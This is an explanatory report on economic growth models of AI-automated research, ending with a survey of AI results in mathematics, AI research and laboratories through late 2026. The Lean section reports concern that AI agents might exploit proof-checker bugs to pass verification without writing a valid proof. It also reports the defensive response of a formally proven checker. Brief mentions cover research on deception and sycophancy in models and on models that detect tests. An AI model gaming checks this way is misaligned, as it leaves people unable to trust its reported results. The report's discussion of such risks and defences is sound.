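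As with a one-time increase in the number of researchers, long-run growth stays the same, but technology ends up m^(1/β) times as high as it would have been. With m = 1.25 and β = 3.1, the gain is about 7.5 percent. If technology had been growing 1.5 percent a year, its growth would jump to about 1.9 percent, lose half of the increase in about 13 years, and eventually return to 1.5 percent.

| Share of research time made instantaneous | Research output | Technology in the long run |
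|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 7.5% higher |
| 50% | 2 times | 25% higher |
| 90% | 10 times | 110% higher |
| 99% | 100 times | 340% higher |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Computers could therefore have transformed calculation, drafting and literature searches without much visible effect on growth. An extra 0.4 points of growth, fading over a few decades, would be easy to mistake for ordinary economic fluctuations.

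### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. They treat American business as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. A company switches to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at their tasks faster than people do at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

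They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as much but had taken over none of the tasks that people still did in 1950. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Because of weak links, ever better machines on the same tasks would soon have added little, so growth depended on moving more tasks to machines.

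The measurement behind this figure is rough. Nobody has kept statistics on which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the decades. It estimated the automated share at about a third in 1950 and four fifths in 2023. With a σ of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have shrunk. If tasks had moved to machines half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage could have been as small as 0.1 points a year, and little growth could be attributed to automation. Companies also probably wouldn't have improved machines so much if they could never put them to new uses.

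Growth may have stayed steady because computers continued a process that was already contributing to it. According to the accounting, each year since 1950 machines have taken over roughly 2 percent of the tasks people still did, though the pace has slowed slightly since 2000.

### Other explanations

**Ideas got harder to find.** Computers may have made researchers much more productive and kept growth from slowing. Jones takes this possibility seriously for earlier inventions too. Suppose recorded research effort grew 4.6 percent a year and computers raised its output by another 1 percent a year. Then β would have to be about 3.7 instead of 3.1 to fit technology growth of 1.5 percent a year. Without computers, technology would have grown only 1.2 percent a year.

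This explanation is compatible with weak links, which would account for computers' modest contribution. It is difficult to test because nobody can observe how research would have gone without computers. If it is right, one might expect research productivity to have fallen more slowly in fields that used computers heavily. Bloom and colleagues' figures show no clear pattern, since research productivity fell more slowly for chips than for corn seed but faster for chips than in the economy as a whole. These fields also differ in many other ways.

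Kurzweil argues that statistics missed the gains because GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. FAI recounts his estimate that social media were worth over $1 trillion a year to Americans around 2019, though they added only about $36 billion in advertising to GDP. He reached the larger figure by valuing users' time as if they could have spent it earning money.

Even that generous estimate is too small to explain the slowdown. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. He also found that the slowdown was no worse in countries where people used more information technology. Earlier statistics had missed the value of free radio and television too, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error had grown. Mismeasured output also cannot explain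 why each approved drug came to cost more to develop.

**Computers went to other uses.** FAI also cites research by Mark Aguiar and his colleagues, who found that better video games led young men to work less. Working less could reduce total output, but it does not explain slow growth in output per hour. Playing games at work would reduce both, but the time spent playing would have to keep increasing to hold growth down year after year.

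Administrative work could have used up the time that computers saved researchers. In surveys, scientists with US government grants reported spending 42 percent of their research time on administrative tasks in 2005 and 44 percent in 2018. This share hardly grew, so it cannot explain much of the slowdown after 2004. No comparable surveys cover the decades when computers first arrived. Even recovering the whole 42 percent would be another one-time gain, raising the level of technology by about 19 percent in the long run.

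Weak links in the research process and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are the explanations that fit the record best. Together they explain why tools improved so much at individual tasks, while finished drugs and better chips did not arrive faster and economic growth did not speed up.

### How automation could raise the growth rate

In the example, m rises once and then stays constant. If machines kept taking over research tasks, m would keep growing, and the long-run growth rate of technology would be

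g = (growth rate of S + growth rate of m)/β.

With β at 3.1, raising technology growth by one percentage point requires m to grow 3.1 percent a year. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, the share of research time that still needs people must then halve about every 22 years, from 80 percent to 40, then 20. Past growth already includes the effects of past automation, so growth would accelerate only if tasks moved to machines faster than before. If people had to keep doing even a small fixed share of the tasks, m would eventually stop growing.

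Automation can also loosen the link between research and population. When machines do much of the research, higher output pays for more machines, which help find more ideas, which raise output again. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of this loop in a number, Φ (phi). Faster-improving machines and a larger share of income going to machines raise Φ, while a higher β lowers it. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at the rate n, output per person eventually grows at the rate

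Φn/(1 − Φ).

With population growth of 1 percent, the steady growth rate is 1 percent a year when Φ is 0.5 and 4 percent when Φ is 0.8. When Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. The formula applies only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking toward zero. Computers have not reduced people's share of research tasks that far, since people have continued to choose the problems, run most of the experiments and judge the results.

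## Models of automated research, 2017–2026

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson describes a loop that ran for most of history, in which new ideas raised output, higher output soon led to more people, and more people found more ideas. The loop would explain why growth sped up over thousands of years. Davidson dates its end to about 1880, when people began having fewer children as output rose. Since then, higher output has not by itself produced more researchers, and growth at the frontier has stopped accelerating.

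Companies can buy more computers but not more people, so computers that do research would restore the feedback loop between economic output and research. Models of AI and growth differ mostly in how strong and how fast this loop would be.

### When automation replaces the present mechanism

One way to tell whether automated research has changed the source of growth is to ask what would happen if the population stopped growing. With only human researchers, technology would advance more and more slowly, because ideas get harder to find. If AI only tripled each researcher's output, technology would end up more advanced but its growth would still fade, so AI would have extended the present mechanism. If growth instead held steady or sped up, AI would have replaced that mechanism.

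The outcome depends on how much further research an increase in research eventually pays for. Suppose machines do all research and companies spend a constant share of output on them. If β is 3.1, raising research effort by 1 percent improves technology by about 0.32 percent. Output rises by about 0.48 percent once companies have bought the extra equipment that better technology makes worthwhile, and the added output pays for about 0.48 percent more machine researchers. Each increase in research is about half as large as the one before, so growth fades.

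Even complete automation of research would not sustain growth without more people if machine researchers never got cheaper or better. Output per person would eventually grow nearly twice as fast as with human researchers, but its growth rate would still be proportional to population growth. For growth to continue with a constant population, a 1 percent increase in research has to lead to at least another 1 percent increase. If it leads to more, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

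### Automation one task at a time

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as a continuation of the automation that began with textile looms and steam engines. In their model, machines take over one task after another in producing goods and ideas. As long as some essential task needs people, growth may depend on that task, however good machines become at the others. If machines take over every task, growth can become explosive.

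The simplest version of an explosion has a single equation, in which the capability of machines, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^p.

Percentage growth slows over time if p is below 1 and stays constant if p is 1. If p is above 1, growth accelerates so quickly that A becomes infinite on a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by that date.

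This equation combines all the relevant factors into one number, so it does not show whether p depends more on better programs, better chips or the money to buy them.

### Loops through software, chips and output

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separated these influences. Their model has research sectors that help one another, and an economy that pays for them. To see how their explosion condition works, suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent while the number of people stays the same. The increase has four effects:

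- In software research, AI takes over a share f(software) of people's tasks, so research effort rises by that share of 1 percent. Software then improves by f(software)/β(software) percent, and each chip can run more AI workers.
- Hardware research works the same way. Chips improve by f(hardware)/β(hardware) percent, so each dollar buys more computing power.
- General research improves technology in the rest of the economy by f(general)/β(general) percent. The economy also accumulates more equipment, which raises the effect on output to f(general)/(ℓ × β(general)) percent, where ℓ is labor's share of income.
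- AI also does some of the work of producing goods and services. Once the economy has enough equipment for the additional workers, output rises by f(goods) percent.

Higher output pays for more chips, so all four effects increase the number of AI workers again. Growth becomes explosive if they add up to more than the original 1 percent:

f(software)/β(software) + f(hardware)/β(hardware) + f(general)/(ℓ × β(general)) + f(goods) > 1.

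Davidson and his coauthors use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. If labor receives two thirds of income, AI's share of tasks has a weight of 1 in software research, 5 in hardware research, about 0.5 in general research and 1 in goods production. These weights add up to about 7.5, so automating 1/7.5 of the tasks in all four areas, or 13 percent, is enough for an explosion. The first three rows of the table are their thresholds, and the other rows follow from the same condition.

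| Work that AI automates | Share of people's tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four kinds equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% |
| Goods production alone | 100% |
| General research alone | Impossible |

In the two rows with 100 percent, growth would continue without more people but would not accelerate. General research alone cannot reach the threshold because, with a β of 3.1, each round of the loop is only half as large as the last.

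Growth rises sharply as the economy approaches the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for a general audience, the same four economists calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the steady growth rate. Growth statistics might therefore show little effect for a long time, then a large one from a few more percentage points of automation.

The low thresholds depend heavily on hardware's β of 0.2, which comes from the history of chip density. If future chips had a β of 1, like software, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to about 29 percent. Doubling the β for software would raise the threshold by only one percentage point.

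### The six-year simulation

In Davidson and colleagues' best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Fully automating software research contributes exactly 1 to the explosion condition, which is the threshold for an explosion. The 5 percent elsewhere adds about 0.3, mostly through hardware, and pushes the total past that threshold.

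The simulation leaves out bottlenecks because it combines tasks with a Cobb-Douglas equation, which sets σ, the ease of substituting one task for another, at exactly 1. Each doubling of performance on a task then raises output by the same percentage. If calculation accounts for a fifth of research costs and computers become 100 million times better at it, research output rises about 40-fold. No such jump followed the spread of computers, which counts against the Cobb-Douglas version.

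Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter. When σ is below 1, adding more AI workers to the same tasks helps less and less, which weakens the loop, an effect they call endogenous dampening. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In that case, passing the 13 percent threshold does not ensure explosive growth, because the economy could slow down again if automation stopped there. They also note that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

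### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also find that automation can make growth explosive, but they expect this to happen slowly. In the January 2026 draft of their paper, which they describe as very preliminary, research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too. They set σ at 0.5 and fit the model to American automation since 1950. The resulting strength of the loop, Φ, is 1.4, well above the threshold of 1 at which growth no longer requires a growing population.

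Output per person is nevertheless only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. In their simplified version of the loop, growth that starts at the rate g reaches a singularity after

1/((Φ − 1) × g)

years. With a Φ of 1.4 and growth of 1.4 percent a year, this takes about 178 years. If the loop started at 50 percent a year with the same Φ, it would take five. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year. A loop that runs mainly through AI research therefore starts much faster than one that runs through the whole economy.

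The forecasts differ so much because of two assumptions. Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage of a long-running process in which machines improve about 5 percentage points a year faster than people, while Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent progress in AI. Davidson and colleagues also let fast progress in automated tasks make up for slow progress in the rest, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model the slow tasks limit total output.

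Two static calculations show how strong this constraint is. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so making every software task instantaneous and free would raise output by about 2 percent. Doing the same for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, would raise output by 50 percent. Spread over a decade, that gain would still add about 4 percentage points to annual growth.

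Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures because nobody knows whether machines will eventually do every task. Growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do everything, and also if people's share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year. The three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so growth could speed up for several generations without anyone being able to tell whether its new source would last.

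If AI also raised research productivity by 25 percent in a single permanent step, output per person in this model would be 22 percent above trend after 20 years instead of 4 percent. The effect of the same improvement on growth fades in Jones's basic equation, but a loop with a Φ above 1 magnifies it.

### Computers and experiments as limits

Building chip factories takes years, so some economists ask whether AI progress could accelerate on the computers that already exist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) holds the number of human researchers and computing power constant. AI can then improve research either by becoming more efficient, so that the same computers do more work on tasks it already performs, or by becoming more capable, so that it can perform new tasks.

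He shows that neither greater efficiency nor greater capability in AI is enough by itself. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people hold back research. If it only becomes more capable, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. For progress to accelerate, a doubling of cumulative research has to more than double both the work that AI does with the existing computers and the most research that people's remaining tasks would allow if AI labor were unlimited.

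Tadepalli estimates that doubling research produces about 1.07 doublings of the first quantity and 3.45 of the second. Both estimates exceed 1, but their uncertainty ranges extend well below it. AI progress accelerated in 49 percent of many simulations with different plausible values. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

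In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure how strong the loop is now. They multiply three quantities: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, and how much greater capabilities add to research. They put the first at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. Given their estimate of the second quantity, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

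Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity after the company's models had improved by 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, which makes the feedback loop a little over half as strong as an explosion would require. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 percent is an average since February 2025, and the effect of each point seems to be increasing. Tadepalli's even odds of an eventual explosion do not contradict this calculation, because he extrapolates the automation of further tasks and the calculation is based on past gains.

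In all three models, the return to software research is about 1, almost exactly on the borderline. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely partly on the same estimates of past algorithmic progress. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold efficiency gains a year, depending on the method and on which parts of AI development they cover.

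Researchers also need computers for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for purposes other than the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes. When they allow for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the elasticity of substitution (σ) falls to about zero, which means more researchers would achieve little without more computers. The right estimate depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model.

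*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* relies on limited data, so estimates from other parts of the economy are a useful comparison. Studies of American manufacturing estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at about 0.7. If the same value held in AI research and experiments made up half of its cost, unlimited free researchers would raise its output only about fivefold. An intelligence explosion would then stop early unless companies could also get many more chips.

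Outside AI, research often needs physical equipment, materials and test subjects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical inputs. The exponent of 0.7 comes from labor's share of research spending. With the same physical inputs, 1,000 times as much thinking produces about 126 times as much research effort.

One can use this equation to calculate how much research a century of technological progress in a decade would require. If technology normally advances 1.5 percent a year and β is 3.1, research effort would have to average about 220 times its present level over the ten years. With no additional laboratories, the amount of thinking would have to rise more than 2,000-fold. The equation is another Cobb-Douglas one, so it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If some experiments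 are indispensable, even a 2,000-fold increase in thinking would not be enough.

Money may also run short. AI companies have bought chips so quickly partly because investors expecting future profits have paid for them. If output does not grow fast enough to support such spending, the supply of new computers will slow. Cunningham and colleagues also mention political resistance, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

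### Automating everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think that most models of this kind give research too large a role. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that private and public research together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth after 1988, only about a fifth of the roughly 1.9 percent annual growth in output per hour. Additional capital accounts for about half, and better management and learning by doing for much of the rest. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so there is more to gain from automating ordinary work.

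This accounting probably understates the long-run contribution of research, since companies keep adding equipment partly because technology makes more of it worthwhile. By the same figures, research explains half of the growth in total factor productivity, which was about 0.8 percent a year. An average contribution also doesn't measure how strong a new feedback loop would be. In the explosion condition, a given share of automation counts five times as much in hardware research as in goods production, although hardware research employs far fewer people.

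Epoch AI's second argument is that a system able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs. Epoch AI reviewed the 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists. Only six needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those was among the five most important. The others involved handling samples, running equipment and directing studies. Epoch AI therefore expects waves of automation in ordinary jobs before science speeds up dramatically.

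Whether this order holds again depends on σ. If automating 13 to 20 percent of research tasks is enough to speed up growth, AI can do so long before it can run a laboratory. If research is tightly limited by its weakest links, AI must be able to do nearly all of a scientist's tasks before growth speeds up, and Erdil and Barnett are probably right that most other jobs would be automated earlier.

Robin Hanson's explanation for the next growth mode does not depend on research. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that factories can often double their physical capital within weeks or months, while the number of workers grows much more slowly. More machines are of limited use without people to run them, so the economy has had to grow mainly through innovation. If factories could also make substitutes for workers, capital and labor would grow together.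 Hanson thinks the economy could then double every month or so.

This is the case in the table in which AI takes over all goods production. Output is then proportional to capital, K, and each new machine adds as much as the last. If output is a × K, companies reinvest a share s of it, and a share d of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

s × a − d.

Jones and Tonetti assume that American capital is worth about three years' output, that investment takes 20 percent of output, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. These figures give growth of 1.7 percent a year. Even if Americans reinvested their entire output, the economy would grow about 28 percent a year and take between two and three years to double. A monthly doubling would require each unit of capital to produce far more than it does now. Hanson expects this once workers are no longer scarce. But much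 of today's capital is buildings and roads, which take a long time to build, and factories also need land, energy and raw materials.

Hanson is also skeptical of an explosion that starts with AI improving itself. One can imagine thousands of loops in which better tools help make better tools, but by his count growth has sharply accelerated only about five times in all of history, including before humans. He would therefore need strong additional reasons to expect an explosion from this loop in particular. Davidson and colleagues cite measured returns to software and chip research as such reasons. If those returns fall as the remaining improvements get harder, Hanson's objection becomes stronger.

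### Gradual adoption

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI research from those that are useful in the wider economy. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at less orderly work. The result would be a narrower explosion, in which AI research accelerates without a similar change in economic growth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, whose economic effects will take decades, mainly because people adopt technology slowly. After researchers develop a new method, companies have to turn it into useful products, and customers have to change how they work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further. Faster research would shorten only the first step, developing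 the method.

So far, surveys are consistent with slow adoption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. But expectations based on past products could turn out far too low. The case for gradual change depends on people continuing to do the reorganizing. It would be weaker if AI systems could redesign a company's work themselves, or if new companies built around AI could quickly replace slow adopters.

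Forecasts of economic growth show the same division. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years, with others who consider world growth above 30 percent a year plausible. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026), a presentation to economists, traces a disagreement between leading views to whether AI contributes to the production of knowledge at all. A forecast that counts only cheaper work on existing tasks will predict a small gain and then no further growth, because it leaves out the feedback loop between AI and research.

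### The comparison with engineers

The professional engineers Hanlon studies are a historical case of a new method of invention. In a research briefing for the Hoover Institution, he cites current speculation about AI as a reason to study them, though he considers history a limited guide. He points out that standard growth theories usually assume a fixed way of producing new technology, an assumption his model drops.

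Whether a better method of invention speeds up growth permanently depends on β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Engineers averaged about 36 percent more patents each than inventors as a whole. Hanlon's model uses Romer's equation, in which β is 0, so a 36 percent gain in every inventor's productivity would make technology grow 36 percent faster forever. With a β of 3.1, the same gain would eventually leave technology about 10 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and growth would return to its old rate. At that β, AI that only makes researchers more productive would also speed up growth only temporarily.

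The rise of the engineers was also partly self-reinforcing, since growing knowledge drew more people into invention. But everyone who became an engineer had to leave or forgo another occupation, so this feedback could last only until the share of inventors leveled off. A company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its computers allow, so the number of machine researchers could keep rising after the number of people had stopped growing, for as long as the economy could supply the chips and electricity.

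## What AI has done in research by December 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is also one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

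AI has advanced much less evenly in other kinds of research. It has done best where a computer can check the result, and less well where somebody has to run a physical experiment or judge which question is worth asking.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the count of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

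OpenAI's results needed much less guidance. The company began training a new internal model on August 28, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6 the company released hundreds more results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* counts 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

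One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as finding the best one. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, said the AI's proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction, and that she could not read the paper without AI help. The day after the release, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet.

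On October 26, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions, and the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of values. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result does not settle whether P equals NP or offer a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

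Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies also proved another major conjecture, VP≠VNP, on the same day in November. Competing companies can evidently duplicate each other's work with machine researchers, as they do with human ones. The parameter λ in Jones's idea production function accounts for such duplication, and a low λ would reduce the benefit of running more machine researchers.

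Machine research in mathematics is already cheap. OpenAI said that ten results from August cost less than $2,000 each, though Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. If every attempt cost $2,000 and 9 percent succeeded, as in October, each solved problem would cost about $22,000, including the failed attempts. That is far less than a mathematician's annual salary, and nobody had made progress on these problems for at least a decade.

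Some of the problems may have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. An AI model can then find a solution that was always within reach. This explanation fits some of the isolated conjectures better than it fits the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on intensively.

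A solved problem can also be worth little to the economy. One October paper gives a method of multiplying large numbers that breaks a barrier from the 1960s. The old running time grows as n log n, where n is the number of digits. The new method raises the log n factor to a power of about 0.9999999999999. Even for numbers with a billion billion digits, this saves less than a trillionth of the time. The result matters to theorists because it shows that n log n is not the fastest possible running time, but it adds nothing to total factor productivity.

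### Why machine-checked proof suits automation

Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a small program called the kernel can check the whole argument. Suppose an AI model proves a hard theorem in 1 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give a 95 percent chance of at least one valid proof. A computer can use Lean to pick out the valid one, whereas experts might otherwise have to read 300 plausible arguments, which would take nearly six years at one a week. Companies can also use Lean to train models by rewarding only the proofs that pass the check.

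Lean checks also let AI agents work for long periods without supervision. In August, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Automated mathematics still depends on Lean's library, which human mathematicians had been building up for years. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that each result in the library can serve later researchers indefinitely.

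Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

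The last check had become more important during 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some Lean users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent attempt this unless asked. He still built a checker that is formally proven not to accept false results, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

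A Lean check applies only to the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written proof published with it. The check also does not explain the result. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

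People and AI models began working on explanations of the proof within days. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several of these projects. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein directed several AI models in writing a 265-page exposition. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related problems, though its result depends on three published theorems that it has not yet checked in Lean.

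AI can speed up refereeing too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About ninety people with coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

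Few other fields have anything like Lean. A program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and no computer can certify that a drug is safe. Williams says the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over very far beyond mathematics and programming.

### AI research

Research on AI itself is partly checkable, because researchers can often test a new training method by running it. It is also the field where automation could most quickly lead to further automation. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 (MIRI, *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities*, 2026).

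The best outside evidence on the pace comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point, the cause of the speed-up.

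In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings could affect the figure. Leading a project under supervision also does not mean that Claude replaced the people working on it.

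The two estimates do not match under the simplest weak-links calculation. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly, output would be only about 1.35 times as high, and doubling output would require AI to do half of the work instantly. The gap likely exists partly because AI also speeds up the work that people lead, for example by writing their code. More computing power and staff may also explain some of it.

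A single large gain in research productivity could also double the pace temporarily, so METR's comparison of two periods cannot show whether Anthropic has reached the self-reinforcing loop in the growth models.

AI agents have done well on some complete research problems. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The faults were measurable, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try again. Many important safety problems are harder to measure, especially in models that can detect tests.

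AI models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 4 percent of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, they scored near or below chance.

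Experts also disagree with one another, and a proposal they prefer may turn out badly, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than success in research. Still, the newer models' scores contrast sharply with the progress in mathematics. If people have to choose every project, their judgment could limit automated research. Companies may be able to avoid some of this limit by trying many projects, but only where experiments use few resources. Choosing well is much more valuable for an experiment that ties up thousands of chips for weeks.

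### Laboratories and clinical trials

Autonomous laboratories use software to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. One of them, A-Lab, is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. In many cases the software had apparently mistaken a known compound for the intended one. The robots could mix and heat powders around the clock, but an expert still had to interpret the results.

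AI can now predict new materials much faster than laboratories can make them. In 2023, Google DeepMind published about 380,000 crystal structures that its AI had predicted to be stable. A-Lab attempted about 3.4 materials a day, and at that rate one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try them all. Companies can build more laboratories, but each needs money, space, equipment and staff. Most stable crystals also have no obvious use, and finding one requires further tests.

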